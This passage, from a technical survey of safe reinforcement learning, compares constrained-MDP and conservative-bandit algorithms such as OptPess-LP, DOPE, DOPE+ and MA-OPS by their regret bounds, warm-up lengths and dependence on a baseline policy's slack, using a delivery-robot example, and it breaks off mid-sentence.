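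The first term comes from the episodes in which the learner solves the linear program. The optimistic value of each chosen policy is at least R(π⋆), so the regret in these episodes is at most the total amount by which the optimistic values exceed the policies' true values. The reward bonus is of order (SH²/ξ)β, and the expected values of β along the played routes add up to about H√(SAK) over all episodes. Multiplying this sum by SH²/ξ gives (H³/ξ)√(S³AK). The enlarged bonus keeps the learner from getting stuck, but it also takes longer to shrink, which is why the leading term depends on the slack.

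The theorem has several conditions besides a strictly feasible baseline:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and the learner knows the distribution of starting states.
- Transition probabilities, mean rewards and mean costs do not change between episodes.
- Mean rewards and costs at each step lie between 0 and 1, and the noise in the observations has thin tails (formally, it is sub-Gaussian).
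- The learner knows K in advance, because Z depends on it.

The learner also needs the baseline's cost, or an upper bound on it below τ.

For comparison, the linear-programming algorithms of Efroni and colleagues have regret of order H²√(S³AK), with total violations of the same order. Removing the violations therefore multiplies the leading term of the regret bound by H/ξ. Both are upper bounds, so they do not prove that avoiding violations must increase regret this much. Liu and colleagues obtain the same leading term from a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, which needs no known safe policy but may break the limit in its early episodes.

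### An earlier algorithm for known transitions

A year earlier, *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) had paired optimistic rewards with pessimistic costs for constrained decision processes. It assumed that the learner knows the transition probabilities and must learn only the rewards and costs. Its example is a Mars rover whose engineers understand how it moves but do not know which places are dangerous.

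Their algorithm, C-UCRL, runs continuously without returning to a starting state and divides the run into stretches of increasing length. In stretch k, the learner plays the baseline for h steps, updates its estimates, solves a linear program, and plays the solution for (k − 1)h steps. The program has the same form as OptPess-LP's, except that it uses long-run averages instead of totals per episode and the true transitions instead of P̂. Rewards and costs receive the same bonus, with a cap at 1.

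The safety proof is short because the transitions are known. The learner knows exactly how often a policy will visit each state and action in the long run, so the policy's true average cost can exceed its estimate only if the mean cost of some state-action pair exceeds its raised estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, no mean cost does so. The guarantee applies to the average cost each policy would have if the learner played it forever, but it does not limit the cost over the finite time the learner actually plays it.

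Zheng and Ratliff also face the problem that pessimism can exclude the best policy. They bound the lost reward using an exchange rate, which is the extra reward the best policy earns over the baseline divided by its extra cost. For the robot, this rate is (5 − 4)/(0.2 − 0.1), or 10 points per expected collision. If pessimism forces the robot to stay 0.01 collisions further below the limit, it loses 0.1 points per round.

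C-UCRL relies on the baseline, rather than an enlarged reward bonus, to gather the missing data. The baseline must take every action in every state with some minimum long-run frequency. Replaying it in every stretch therefore narrows all the allowances, including those for actions the linear program would never choose. In the three-action example, the baseline would have to sometimes take the best action, so the learner could not get stuck.

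This is a much stronger requirement than strict feasibility. The robot's corridor baseline doesn't meet it because it never enters the lobby. A baseline that took the lobby in one round out of ten would have an expected cost of 0.14, still within the limit, but somebody would have to know that in advance. In Zheng and Ratliff's simulation with two actions, the baseline picks each with probability one half, and the best permitted policy picks the more rewarding one 75% of the time. The learner's average use of that action approached 75% from below and never exceeded it.

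The regret over T steps is of order T^(3/4), up to a logarithmic factor. By stretch k the learner has visited every state and action at least a constant times k times, so its loss per step is of order 1/√k. The stretch lasts kh steps, so it adds a loss of order √k. Over K stretches the total is of order K^(3/2), which is of order T^(3/4) because T is proportional to K². Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 for T = 1,000,000, against 1,000 for a loss that grows like √T. The comparison with OptPess-LP concerns only the rate of growth, because the settings differ.

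Zheng and Ratliff also assume that the linear program has a solution in every stretch. It may have none in the first stretch, when the cost estimates are still near their cap. In practice, they suggest continuing with the baseline until it satisfies the pessimistic constraint, and they leave a theoretical guarantee to future work. OptPess-LP's switching test, with its bound on the number of baseline episodes, provides such a guarantee for the episodic setting.

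*Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) ran C-UCRL without known transitions in its experiments, using empirical estimates of the transition probabilities instead. Zheng and Ratliff's safety proof does not apply to that version, because an estimated model can understate how often a policy reaches a costly state. The SHβ term in OptPess-LP's cost bonus accounts for this error, but it also causes most of the algorithm's long warm-up.

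## Algorithms with tighter estimates

The SHβ term in OptPess-LP's cost bonus is the main cause of its long warm-up. The term is calculated as if every next-state probability were off by the full allowance β and every such error added as much cost as a whole episode. Both assumptions are far too cautious. DOPE relaxes the first, and its successor DOPE+ relaxes the second. Both algorithms keep the rest of the method.

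### Smaller allowances for unlikely moves

After 10,000 tries, the observed frequency of an event with probability one half is typically off by 0.005. For an event with probability 1%, the typical error is only 0.001. OptPess-LP gives both the same allowance. *DOPE* uses one that depends on the estimated probability p̂ of reaching the next state in question:

b = √(4p̂(1 − p̂)L/N) + 14L/(3N), with L = log(2SAHK/δ).

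The learner sums b over all S possible next states to get B. Because the probabilities sum to one, their square roots sum to at most √S, so the first part of B is at most of order √(S/N). The second part shrinks like 1/N, so it hardly matters after enough visits. OptPess-LP's sum, Sβ, is of order S/√N. B is therefore smaller by a factor of √S, and this improvement carries over to the regret bound.

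DOPE then needs an allowance U for the effect of transition errors on the total cost of an episode. With U = 2HB, its estimates are

c⁺ = ĉ + β + U
r⁺ = r̂ + (3H/ξ)β + (H/ξ)U.

Here β covers only errors in the mean costs and rewards, and the logarithm in its formula differs slightly from the one in OptPess-LP. The multiples of H/ξ serve the same purpose as OptPess-LP's enlarged reward bonus.

Whether DOPE adds less than OptPess-LP depends on the environment. Suppose the delivery robot makes a million rounds and has visited one spot 10,000 times. OptPess-LP adds 10.7 collisions there for transition errors. DOPE adds 4.4 if the robot's move always ends in the same position, because p̂(1 − p̂) is then zero for every next state. If all 20 positions are equally likely, DOPE adds 12.8, because 20 positions are too few for its better growth rate to make its addition smaller.

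### Choosing the transition model along with the policy

OptPess-LP plans in a single estimated model, P̂, whereas DOPE optimizes the policy and the transition probabilities together, allowing any probabilities within b of the estimates. DOPE can therefore plan as if an action leads to a rewarding state when the data don't rule that out. Efroni and colleagues had already used this kind of optimism in their algorithm OptCMDP, which does not raise costs. DOPE is "doubly optimistic" because it combines an optimistic model with raised rewards.

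The problem remains a linear program. The unknowns are now z_h(s, a, s′), the probability of being in state s at step h, taking action a and moving to s′. To keep the model's probabilities from exceeding their allowed range, the program requires

z_h(s, a, s′) ≤ (p̂ + b) · Σ_y z_h(s, a, y),

where y runs over all next states, and a matching inequality sets the lower limit. The robot's program grows from 400 unknowns to 8,000.

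The allowance U keeps an unsafe policy from looking safe when the program chooses a model in which a risky action leads somewhere harmless. The true probabilities and the chosen ones both lie within b of P̂, possibly on opposite sides, so they differ by at most 2b for each next state. Each unit of misplaced probability changes the expected future cost by at most H. A policy's true cost therefore exceeds its cost in the chosen model by at most the total of 2HB along its route, and c⁺ already includes that amount.

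*DOPE* uses HB in its cost estimate, and its safety proof bounds the gap between the two models by b. The argument needs 2HB, which *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses when restating the method. Doubling the allowance does not change how the regret bound grows.

The √S saving in *DOPE*'s proof comes from adding up the smaller allowances, whichever model the program chooses, although *DOPE* credits its performance to the double optimism. The optimistic model helps with a different step. Because the true environment is among the models the program may choose, the proof can mix π⋆ with the baseline in that environment instead of in P̂.

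DOPE plays the baseline for a fixed number of episodes, of order H⁴S²A/ξ², a factor of S smaller than OptPess-LP's bound. If the robot is in the same corridor position at a given step of every episode, a warm-up of about ten million episodes is enough in a run of 100 million, whereas OptPess-LP needed more than 35 billion.

After its fixed warm-up, DOPE never tests the baseline again, so it relies on the program continuing to have a solution. Yu and colleagues point out that this can fail, because b may grow as data arrive. If a next state first appears on the 1,001st visit, for example, its estimated probability rises from zero and so does its allowance. Their repair replaces B with an upper bound that depends only on the number of visits:

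B′ = 2√(SL/N) + 14SL/(3N).

B′ never grows, and the regret bound keeps its order but loses the advantage for predictable moves. The robot's warm-up rises again to about ten billion rounds. A learner could instead play the baseline whenever the program has no solution, which would also be safe but is not the published algorithm.

### DOPE in simulation

*DOPE* tests the algorithm in three small environments, with results averaged over 20 runs:

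- **Three states in a circle, with H = 6.** Moving on costs nothing and earns nothing. Staying put earns the number of the state (1, 2 or 3) and has a cost of 1. The limit is an expected cost of 3 per episode.
- **A media player with a buffer of 20 packets, with H = 10.** At each step, a fast service delivers a packet with probability 0.9 and a slow one with probability 0.1. The learner tries to keep the buffer from running empty while using the fast service for at most five steps on average.
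- **A shop that orders stock every day for a week, with H = 7.** It can store six items and faces random demand. The learner maximises revenue under a limit on ordering and storage costs.

(The description of the first environment calls the state number a cost to minimise, but then always moving on would trivially solve the problem, so it must be a reward.)

The other algorithms were OptCMDP, OptPess-LP and, in the first environment only, two versions of AlwaysSafe. AlwaysSafe is a 2021 method that tightens the constraint heuristically. It requires an environment whose safety-relevant features can be separated from the rest, and it has no regret bound.

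DOPE, OptPess-LP and AlwaysSafe never violated the constraint, while OptCMDP violated it repeatedly. DOPE's regret grew linearly at first and then slowed to roughly √K. In the shop, it slowed when the baseline episodes ended. OptPess-LP's regret was still growing linearly when the media player and shop simulations ended, and the regret of both versions of AlwaysSafe also grew linearly. OptCMDP had lower regret than DOPE in the media player and the shop, as expected, since it may explore unsafe policies.

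All the algorithms used their published confidence intervals without rescaling, so OptPess-LP's poor results come from its formulas as published. The baselines made the task easier, however. They were optimal policies for a limit set at 20% of the real one (10% in parts of the appendix), which leaves slack of at least 80% of the real limit. The robot's corridor baseline has slack of only 50%, and the warm-up bound grows like 1/ξ². Computing the experiments' baselines also requires knowing the environment. Baselines closer to the limit gave slightly lower regret.

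### Using the variance of future costs

DOPE still multiplies every transition error by H, the largest possible future cost. Yu and colleagues' DOPE+ uses the fact that such an error matters only if the possible next states have different future costs. If the expected number of future collisions is the same from every position a robot might reach, an error in predicting where it will end up makes no difference.

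In the algebra, V(s′) is the expected future cost from state s′, P the true model and P′ the chosen one. The probabilities in each model sum to one, so subtracting a constant μ from all future costs changes nothing:

Σ (P(s′) − P′(s′)) · V(s′) = Σ (P(s′) − P′(s′)) · (V(s′) − μ).

If μ is the average future cost, the size of the error depends on the variance of V(s′). This variance can be as large as order H² at a single step, so a crude bound on the total over an episode of H steps is order H³.

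The variance cannot be that large at every step. Suppose a ten-step route forks after the first step, with equal probability, into a branch that costs 1 at every later step and a branch that costs nothing. The future cost is 9 or 0, so the variance at the fork is about 20. After the fork the remaining cost is certain, so the variance is zero at every later step. In general, by the law of total variance, the expected variances from the transitions add up to at most the variance of the episode's total cost. That total lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H². Yu and colleagues prove a bound of 2H² on the sum for every policy and every model in the confidence set. The average variance per step is therefore at most of order H, which corresponds to a typical spread of order √H.

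The linear program needs a bonus for each state and action before it has chosen a policy, but the variance depends on the policy. DOPE+ therefore uses a bonus that works for all policies. Its main part is 8√H · B′, compared with 2H · B′ in the repaired version of DOPE. This removes a factor of √H from the growth of the regret bound, although 8√H is smaller than 2H only for episodes of more than 16 steps. For the robot, with H = 10, the multiplier rises from 20 to about 25.

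One of the allowance's extra terms is 10,000 · H²S² times a squared logarithm, divided by the number of visits. With this term, the robot's baseline would need more than 60 trillion rounds to pass the pessimistic cost test.

Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE over 200,000 episodes of 30 steps, in a modified version of the three-state environment. Across five runs, DOPE+ had lower regret and neither algorithm exceeded the limit. With the published constants, however, the extra term would still be above 100,000 per step at the end of the simulation, while the true cost of a whole episode is at most 30. The linear program would then have had no solution, so the simulation presumably used smaller allowances than the safety theorem requires, and its results apply to a less cautious version of DOPE+.

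### The bounds side by side

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors and assumes a slack of at most 1. All three algorithms need essentially the conditions already listed for OptPess-LP.

| Algorithm | Regret that grows with K | Regret that does not | Baseline episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OptPess-LP (2021) | (H³/ξ) · √(S³AK) | H⁵S³A/ξ² | H⁴S³A/ξ² |
| DOPE (2021) | (H³/ξ) · √(S²AK) | H⁹S⁴A/ξ² | H⁴S²A/ξ² |
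| DOPE+ (2024) | (H^2.5/ξ) · √(S²AK) | H⁵S³A/ξ² | H³S²A/ξ² |

DOPE's theorem gives only the part of the regret bound that grows with K, and the other part comes from its proof. For the robot, the growing part is 4.5 times smaller for DOPE than for OptPess-LP, and another 3.2 times smaller for DOPE+. But it exceeds the other part only after about 16 billion rounds for OptPess-LP, 10²² for DOPE and 3 trillion for DOPE+. The growth rates are therefore of little use for comparing the algorithms over runs of realistic length. The bounds are also worst-case, so actual regret can be much lower.

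In problems without a constraint, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order H^1.5 · √(SAK). The same limit applies here, since a constraint with zero costs restricts nothing. If the slack ξ is proportional to H, the part of DOPE+'s bound that grows with K is H^1.5 · S√(AK). This matches the limit's dependence on H and exceeds the limit by a factor of √S. With less slack, the gap is wider by a further factor of H/ξ.

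### When there are too many states to list

All three algorithms solve a program with at least one unknown for every state, action and step. If the robot's state also recorded where each of 30 people stood among the 20 positions, there would be more than 10³⁹ states. Kitamura and colleagues keep the zero-violation guarantee in such problems by describing each pair of state and action with d numbers, called features. They assume a linear CMDP, in which transition probabilities, rewards and safety values are all linear in these features. Data from one state then improve the estimates for others. The error allowance for a pair depends on how well past data cover its combination of features, so it can be small even in a state the learner has never visited.

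Their algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, replaces the linear program with a score for each action:

score = optimistic reward value + extra bonus + λ · pessimistic safety value.

A higher safety value means a safer policy. The policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(score/κ), where κ is a small constant. The extra bonus compensates for the pessimism, as the enlarged reward bonus does in OptPess-LP, and a larger λ puts more weight on safety. Before each episode, the learner searches for a small λ that still gives a safe policy:

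1. If the policy with the largest allowed λ fails the pessimistic safety check, the learner plays the baseline.
2. If the policy with λ = 0 passes, the learner plays it.
3. Otherwise, the learner repeatedly halves the interval between a λ that fails and a larger one that passes, and finally plays the policy for the larger one.

With exact values, raising λ always makes the policy safer, but the estimates may not follow this pattern. The learner still stays safe because it plays only the baseline or a policy that has passed the check. The number of halvings grows in proportion to H, up to logarithmic factors, and the amount of computation does not depend on the number of states. An earlier algorithm for linear CMDPs took computing time of order K^H, or 10³⁰ for the robot's 1,000 rounds of ten steps, and could still break the limit.

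The regret of OPSE-LCMDP is of order (1/ξ) · √(d⁵H⁸K), plus a term of order 1/ξ² that grows at most logarithmically with K. The number of baseline episodes is at most of order d³H⁴/ξ², up to a logarithmic factor. The method is useful when a few features describe a very large number of states, but it is a poor choice when there are few states. Describing the original robot problem exactly would take one feature for each of its 40 state–action pairs, which would make the factor d^2.5 about 10,000, compared with 28 for the factor S√A in DOPE+'s bound.

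The guarantee holds only if the designer knows the right features and the linear relationship is exact. If the relationship is only approximate, the confidence bounds may fail, and a policy that passes the safety check could still break the limit. Kitamura and colleagues also assume that the reward and safety functions are known, so the learner estimates only the transitions, though they consider it straightforward to extend the method to unknown functions.

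## What the baseline's slack costs in regret

The regret bounds for OptPess-LP, DOPE and DOPE+ all depend on the slack ξ through two terms. The first scales with 1/ξ² and does not grow with the number of episodes. It reflects the start of learning, when the learner cannot yet show that anything except the baseline is safe. The second scales with 1/ξ and grows with the number of episodes, because even when the learner can play better policies, it has to stay below the limit to allow for its remaining estimation error.

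### A simplified model

An illustrative model, much simpler than any of the algorithms, separates the two costs. The learner overstates every policy's expected cost by the same amount Δ, including the baseline's. It already knows which policy is best, and that policy, π⋆, costs exactly τ. The learner plays π⋆ with probability γ and the baseline otherwise. The true cost of this mixture is c₀ + γξ, so it passes a cautious cost test if

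c₀ + γξ + Δ ≤ τ, which means γ ≤ 1 − Δ/ξ.

While Δ is at least ξ, no positive γ passes, and the learner plays only the baseline. This is the warm-up. Once Δ is below ξ, the learner plays the baseline with probability Δ/ξ, so it loses on average

(R(π⋆) − R(π⁰)) · Δ/ξ

per episode, where R(π⋆) − R(π⁰) is the reward gap between the best policy and the baseline.

Suppose Δ = 5/√k in episode k and H = 10, so the reward gap is at most 10. The warm-up lasts 25/ξ² episodes. Over a million episodes, the values of Δ add up to about 10,000, so the later loss is at most about 10 × 10,000/ξ = 100,000/ξ.

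| | Slack of 1 | Slack of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the warm-up | 25 episodes | 2,500 episodes |
| Largest possible loss in the warm-up | 250 | 25,000 |
| Bound on the later loss, over a million episodes | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The same bound per episode | 0.1 | 1 |

Dividing the slack by ten makes the warm-up a hundred times longer but the later loss only ten times larger. In a long enough run, the later loss still exceeds the warm-up loss. With a slack of 0.1, this happens after about 5,600 episodes.

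The delivery robot has a slack of 0.1 but a reward gap of only one point, so in this model it loses an average of about 0.1 points per round over a million rounds. In a run of 1,000 rounds, it never leaves the warm-up.

The later loss continues throughout the run only because π⋆ is exactly on the limit. If the cost of π⋆ were 0.05 below τ, the learner could play it in every episode once Δ fell to 0.05, after 10,000 episodes, and would lose nothing more.

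This makes it hard to isolate the effect of slack in experiments. In *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) simulated a bandit, a decision problem with a single step per round. Its four actions had mean rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and mean costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. The baseline was the zero-cost action, so its slack equalled the threshold. Regret grew as they lowered the threshold to 0.2, although the best action stayed the same. But lowering the threshold also removed the gap between the best action's cost and the threshold, so the baseline's reduced slack may explain only part of the increase.

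### When only some episodes provide new data

In the simplified model, Δ shrinks in every episode, whichever policy the learner plays, but a real learner may find out little about π⋆ while it plays the baseline. Small slack then seems to increase regret in two ways, because the learner tries π⋆ less often and its estimate of the cost improves more slowly. Consistent with this, the regret bound that Stradi and colleagues proved for their coin-flipping algorithm grows like √K/ξ² when the slack is below 1. However, Zuo and Stradi have since proved a bound of order √K/ξ for the same algorithm.

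A small calculation shows why the slack need not enter twice. Suppose the learner knows the baseline's cost exactly and overstates the cost of π⋆ by e. The mixing rule gives γ = ξ/(ξ + e), so each episode of π⋆ comes with an average of

(1 − γ)/γ = e/ξ

baseline episodes. If e = 5/√n after n episodes of π⋆, then N episodes of π⋆ require about 10√N/ξ baseline episodes. N cannot exceed K, so the total is at most about 10√K/ξ.

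With a slack of 0.1, the learner plays the baseline in about 95,000 of a million episodes. The simplified model gives 97,500, so the more realistic assumption about data makes almost no difference over a long run. The earlier proof lost a factor of H/ξ because it used the lowest possible value of γ, ξ/H, for every episode, even though γ rises as the estimates improve.

A learner that knows the baseline's cost needs no separate warm-up here either, because it can flip its coin from the first episode. With a slack of 0.1, it plays π⋆ about 430 times in the first 2,500 episodes, a period in which the simplified model allows only the baseline. The fixed part of Zuo and Stradi's bound for this algorithm is therefore proportional to 1/ξ instead of 1/ξ². OptPess-LP and its successors have a warm-up because they evaluate the baseline in an estimated model, which at first overestimates its cost.

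If the learner has to measure the baseline's cost first, the 1/ξ² returns, because halving the slack quadruples the time that takes.

### Choosing between two baselines

A designer sometimes has more than one safe policy to use as the baseline. In the simplified model, the loss per episode after the warm-up is Δ times the ratio of the reward gap to the slack, so the baseline with the lower ratio does better over many episodes.

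| | Baseline A | Baseline B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward gap to π⋆ | 1 | 6 |
| Slack | 0.2 | 2 |
| Ratio | 5 | 3 |
| Length of the warm-up | 625 episodes | 6 episodes |
| Total loss over a million episodes | about 49,000 | about 30,000 |

Baseline B earns five points less per episode than baseline A, but it is the better start for runs longer than about 860 episodes. Before that, B has the higher total loss.

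More slack isn't always better. Suppose the delivery robot could also spend a whole round parked in the depot, with no collisions and no reward. Parking has a slack of 0.2, twice that of the corridor, but its reward gap is five points instead of one. The ratio of reward gap to slack is 25 for parking and 10 for the corridor, so the robot should start from the corridor.

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, prove a regret bound with a similar ratio. Its leading term is proportional to

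1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀),

where r₀ is the baseline's mean reward and 1 is the highest possible mean reward. The bound in the 2020 paper had 1 in place of 1 − r₀, so it gave no credit for a baseline that earns well. (One sentence in the 2024 paper claims that learning gets harder as the ratio falls, but the bound itself shows the opposite.)

The ratio in the bound uses the baseline's distance from the highest conceivable reward, which can be far above what π⋆ earns, and this can reverse the ranking of two baselines. A robot round can earn at most 10 points in principle, so the same calculation gives (10 − 4)/0.1 = 60 for the corridor and (10 − 0)/0.2 = 50 for parking. Parking now looks like the better start, although the robot can never earn more than 5 points safely.

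The bounds for longer episodes are even cruder. Like Liu and colleagues, Yu and colleagues replace the reward gap with its largest possible value, H. Their bound therefore depends on the baseline only through its slack, so it too would be lower for a baseline that parks.

### Whether a better algorithm could avoid the cost

All of these are upper bounds on regret. Only a lower bound, which holds for every algorithm, can show that the cost is unavoidable.

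Pacchiano and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret for bandits with a finite set of actions, a special case of their linear setting. No learner can guarantee regret below the order of √(AK) or 1/ξ², whichever is larger. To derive the slack term, they compare two cases in which a rewarding action costs either ξ less than the limit or 2ξ more. Telling these cases apart takes about 1/ξ² tries, because an average of n noisy costs has an error of about 1/√n.

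The lower bound implies that a fixed amount of regret, of order 1/ξ², is unavoidable in the worst case, but not that √K has to be multiplied by 1/ξ. With a slack of 0.1 and a million rounds, the lower bound is 1,000 and the upper bound of √K/ξ is 10,000, ignoring constants and the number of actions.

Stradi and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret of √K/ρ, where the Slater margin ρ is the largest slack that any policy attains, rather than the baseline's own slack. The bound applies to every learner whose total violation grows more slowly than √K, so allowing a few violations does not remove the factor of 1/ρ. The algorithms of Efroni and colleagues avoid this factor because they permit total violations of order √K.

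Zuo and Stradi prove the same term with two environments that a learner can hardly tell apart. The most rewarding action has a constraint cost of exactly τ in one and about 1/√K more in the other, a difference of 0.001 in a run of a million episodes. A learner that must be safe in both has to offset the possible excess by mixing in other actions. If the largest available slack, ρ, is 0.1, it needs them in about 1% of episodes, because 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If the most rewarding action is in fact safe, the learner loses reward unnecessarily in those 10,000 episodes, which matches √K/ρ.

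A gap remained between this lower bound and the upper bound of √K/ξ, because a baseline may have much less slack than the safest policy in the environment. Zuo and Stradi close it with an algorithm called MA-OPS (Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search), which first looks for a better baseline:

1. The learner finds the policy with the most slack under optimistic estimates. This slack, ρ⁺, is an upper estimate of ρ.
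2. If the original baseline's slack is at least half of ρ⁺, the learner keeps that baseline and ends the search.
3. Otherwise, it computes a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's slack. If that is at least half of ρ⁺, the new policy becomes the baseline and the search ends.
4. If neither test succeeds, the learner mixes the new policy with the original baseline by the usual coin flip, collects data until the new policy has run once, and repeats the steps.

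With high probability, every episode of the search is safe, and the final baseline has a slack of at least ρ/2. The learner then runs the coin-flipping algorithm of Stradi and colleagues from that baseline. Total regret is of order

√K/ρ + 1/(ξρ),

leaving out logarithmic factors and the size of the environment.

The original slack, ξ, now affects only the regret added by the search. The search needs about 1/ρ² episodes of unfamiliar policies. The overstated cost estimates for these episodes exceed the limit by a total of order 1/ρ, and dividing this excess by ξ gives the number of baseline episodes needed to offset it. With ξ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, that means about 100 exploratory episodes and 1,000 baseline episodes. Over a million episodes, the part of the regret bound that grows with the number of episodes falls from 100,000 to 10,000, and the search adds only about 1,000.

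The regret from searching is also unavoidable. The matching lower bound uses the pair of worlds in which safety limits exploration to a probability of about ξ/ρ per episode. The learner needs about 1/ρ² observations to tell the worlds apart, and therefore about 1/(ξρ) episodes. The proof covers margins of up to 1/8 and uses a one-step problem with three actions. The theorem is for rewards that may change arbitrarily between episodes, although the worlds in the proof outline differ only in their costs.

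For a particular environment, the search may not be worthwhile. The bound on its length also contains H²X²A, where X counts each position at each step as a separate state. For the robot, X = 200, so the bound is of order 800 million rounds, and the corridor already has the largest slack of any route. If the robot could also park, the search might replace the corridor with parking, because the search ignores rewards, and this would raise the ratio of reward gap to slack from 10 to 25. The regret bound applies to the worst case over all environments and does not guarantee an improvement in each one.

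### The cost of ending with a safe policy

A strict limit also makes learning harder when violations during learning do no harm. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) studies a learner with a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. The learner only has to return a good policy at the end, so it doesn't need to explore safely, and it has no baseline.

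They consider discounted problems, in which later rewards count for less, so H here stands for the effective length of an episode. If the final policy may earn ε less than the best permitted policy and also exceed the limit by ε, about SAH³/ε² samples are enough, as in a problem with no constraint. If the policy must respect the limit exactly, the number rises to

SAH⁵/(ρ²ε²),

and no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. The strict version therefore takes (H/ρ)² times as many samples. For H = 10, that is a factor of 100 with a margin of 1 and 10,000 with a margin of 0.1.

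This factor also follows from the simplified model. To be sure of staying within the limit, the learner has to aim below it by the estimation error Δ, which can lower its reward by up to HΔ/ρ. To lose no more than ε, it needs an estimation error of at most ερ/H instead of ε. Estimation error shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size, so reducing it by a factor of H/ρ takes (H/ρ)² times as much data.

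*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) reaches the same order, SAH⁵/(ρ²ε²), for a learner that must collect data by running whole episodes in the environment. The guarantee covers only the policy the learner returns, so the episodes it runs during learning may be unsafe.

### Exploring before the reward is known

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) studies a learner that explores without a reward, so it cannot lose reward by being cautious. The learner knows the cost function and threshold, starts from a baseline with slack, and must keep every exploratory episode safe. It then receives a reward function, possibly with a new constraint, and must compute a policy within ε of the best without collecting more data. The paper measures performance by the number of exploratory episodes the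 learner needs.

The SWEET algorithm computes an uncertainty for each policy, which bounds the error in that policy's estimated value under any reward or cost function. The learner plays the baseline until the baseline passes a midpoint test like the one in OptPess-LP. After that, it plays the most uncertain policy among those whose estimated cost plus uncertainty is at most τ. It stops when even that policy's uncertainty is small.

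The best policy under the new reward may have been too risky to play during exploration. SWEET can still evaluate it, because the learner could have played a mixture of that policy with a safer one. The uncertainty of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the uncertainties of its parts. If the risky policy has weight p in a safe mixture, its uncertainty is therefore at most 1/p times the mixture's. With a larger margin, p can be larger, and the learner can stop exploring sooner.

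If only the exploration has to be safe, the number of episodes is at most of order

(HS²A/ρ²) · (1/ε² + 1/ξ²),

up to logarithmic factors, where ρ is the Slater margin of the exploration constraint. Huang and colleagues scale rewards and costs so that neither exceeds 1 over a whole episode. The baseline's slack appears only in the second term in the brackets, which does not depend on ε. It pays for the warm-up, and a demand for more accuracy does not increase it.

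With ε = 0.01, ξ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, the two terms are 10,000 and 400, so the slack accounts for about 4% of the total. It would account for half if the required accuracy ε were 0.05. The factor 1/ρ² matters more, since it multiplies the total by 4 here and would multiply it by 100 at ρ = 0.1. The phrase "nearly no additional" in the title is therefore accurate only if the margin is treated as a constant.

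If the final policy must also satisfy a new constraint, the first term becomes 1/(ε²m²), where m is a lower bound on the Slater margin under every constraint that may arise. If m is 0.1, the first term is multiplied by 100, but the slack term stays the same.

The slack has a larger effect in the paper's version for very large state spaces, which assumes that a small number of features describes the transitions but that the learner has to discover them. This version needs some random actions to get varied data, so at each of two steps per episode it replaces the planned action with a uniformly random one with probability ξ/6. This raises the episode's expected cost by at most ξ/3. With a slack of 0.05, each replacement happens less than 1% of the time. In the bound on the number of episodes, the term that depends on ε now also has ξ² in its denominator, so halving the slack makes that term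 at least four times larger.

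## Keeping total return above a fraction of a baseline's

Some organisations have no separate safety limit but need to avoid losing much reward while a learner experiments. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a fictional company that earns money from clicks on its website. The manager wants to try new content, but revenue must never fall more than 10% behind what the current site would have earned.

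Their condition is the basis of conservative exploration. If the baseline's expected return per episode is R₀, the learner must satisfy

R(π₁) + R(π₂) + … + R(πₖ) ≥ (1 − α) · k · R₀ for every k.

The company's α is 0.1. As with zero violation, the guarantee holds for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. Wu and colleagues consider a fixed set of actions and one step per episode. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) lets the available actions and the baseline's choice change from round to round. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extends the condition to problems where actions also change the state.

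This setting has no cost function, so π⋆ is the policy with the highest expected return. Any baseline with a positive return has slack, because it earns αR₀ more per episode than the condition requires.

The condition applies to a running total, so good episodes can offset bad ones. Suppose the baseline earns 0.6 per episode, α is 0.1, and a learner has earned 0.8 in each of 10,000 episodes. Its total is then 2,600 above the floor, and it would still meet the condition if it earned nothing in the next 4,800 episodes. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) applies the floor to every episode instead.

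The permitted loss also grows with the length of the run. Over 10,000 episodes, the same condition lets a learner fall 600 behind the baseline. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) sets a tighter limit for bandits in which the learner picks several actions at once, allowing the expected total loss relative to the baseline to grow only logarithmically.

The condition applies to expected returns, as the zero-violation guarantee does. Garcelon and colleagues reject a version for realised returns because even π⋆ could violate it through bad luck. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) constrains realised reward, but it assumes that the baseline's reward is constant and known, so each play of the baseline adds a known amount to the total.

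### Saving credit for exploration

With a baseline return of 0.6 and α = 0.1, the floor rises by 0.54 per episode, so each baseline episode widens the margin between the total return and the floor by 0.06. An unfamiliar policy that may return 0 could reduce that margin by 0.54, so the learner has to run the baseline nine times first. The total is then 5.4, which is also the floor for ten episodes, so the constraint still holds if the tenth episode returns 0.

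As the learner collects data, it can prove that its new policies earn more, and they need less credit.

| Lower bound on the new policy's return | Credit gained or used | Baseline episodes needed, starting from no credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.54 | 9 |
| 0.3 | −0.24 | 4 |
| 0.48 | −0.06 | 1 |
| 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +0.16 | 0 |

Before running a policy that may return nothing, the agent must run the baseline for (1 − α)/α episodes, whatever the baseline's return. That is 9 episodes for α = 0.1 and 999 for α = 0.001.

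CUCB-VI, the algorithm of Garcelon and colleagues for episodes of fixed length, applies this test before each episode k:

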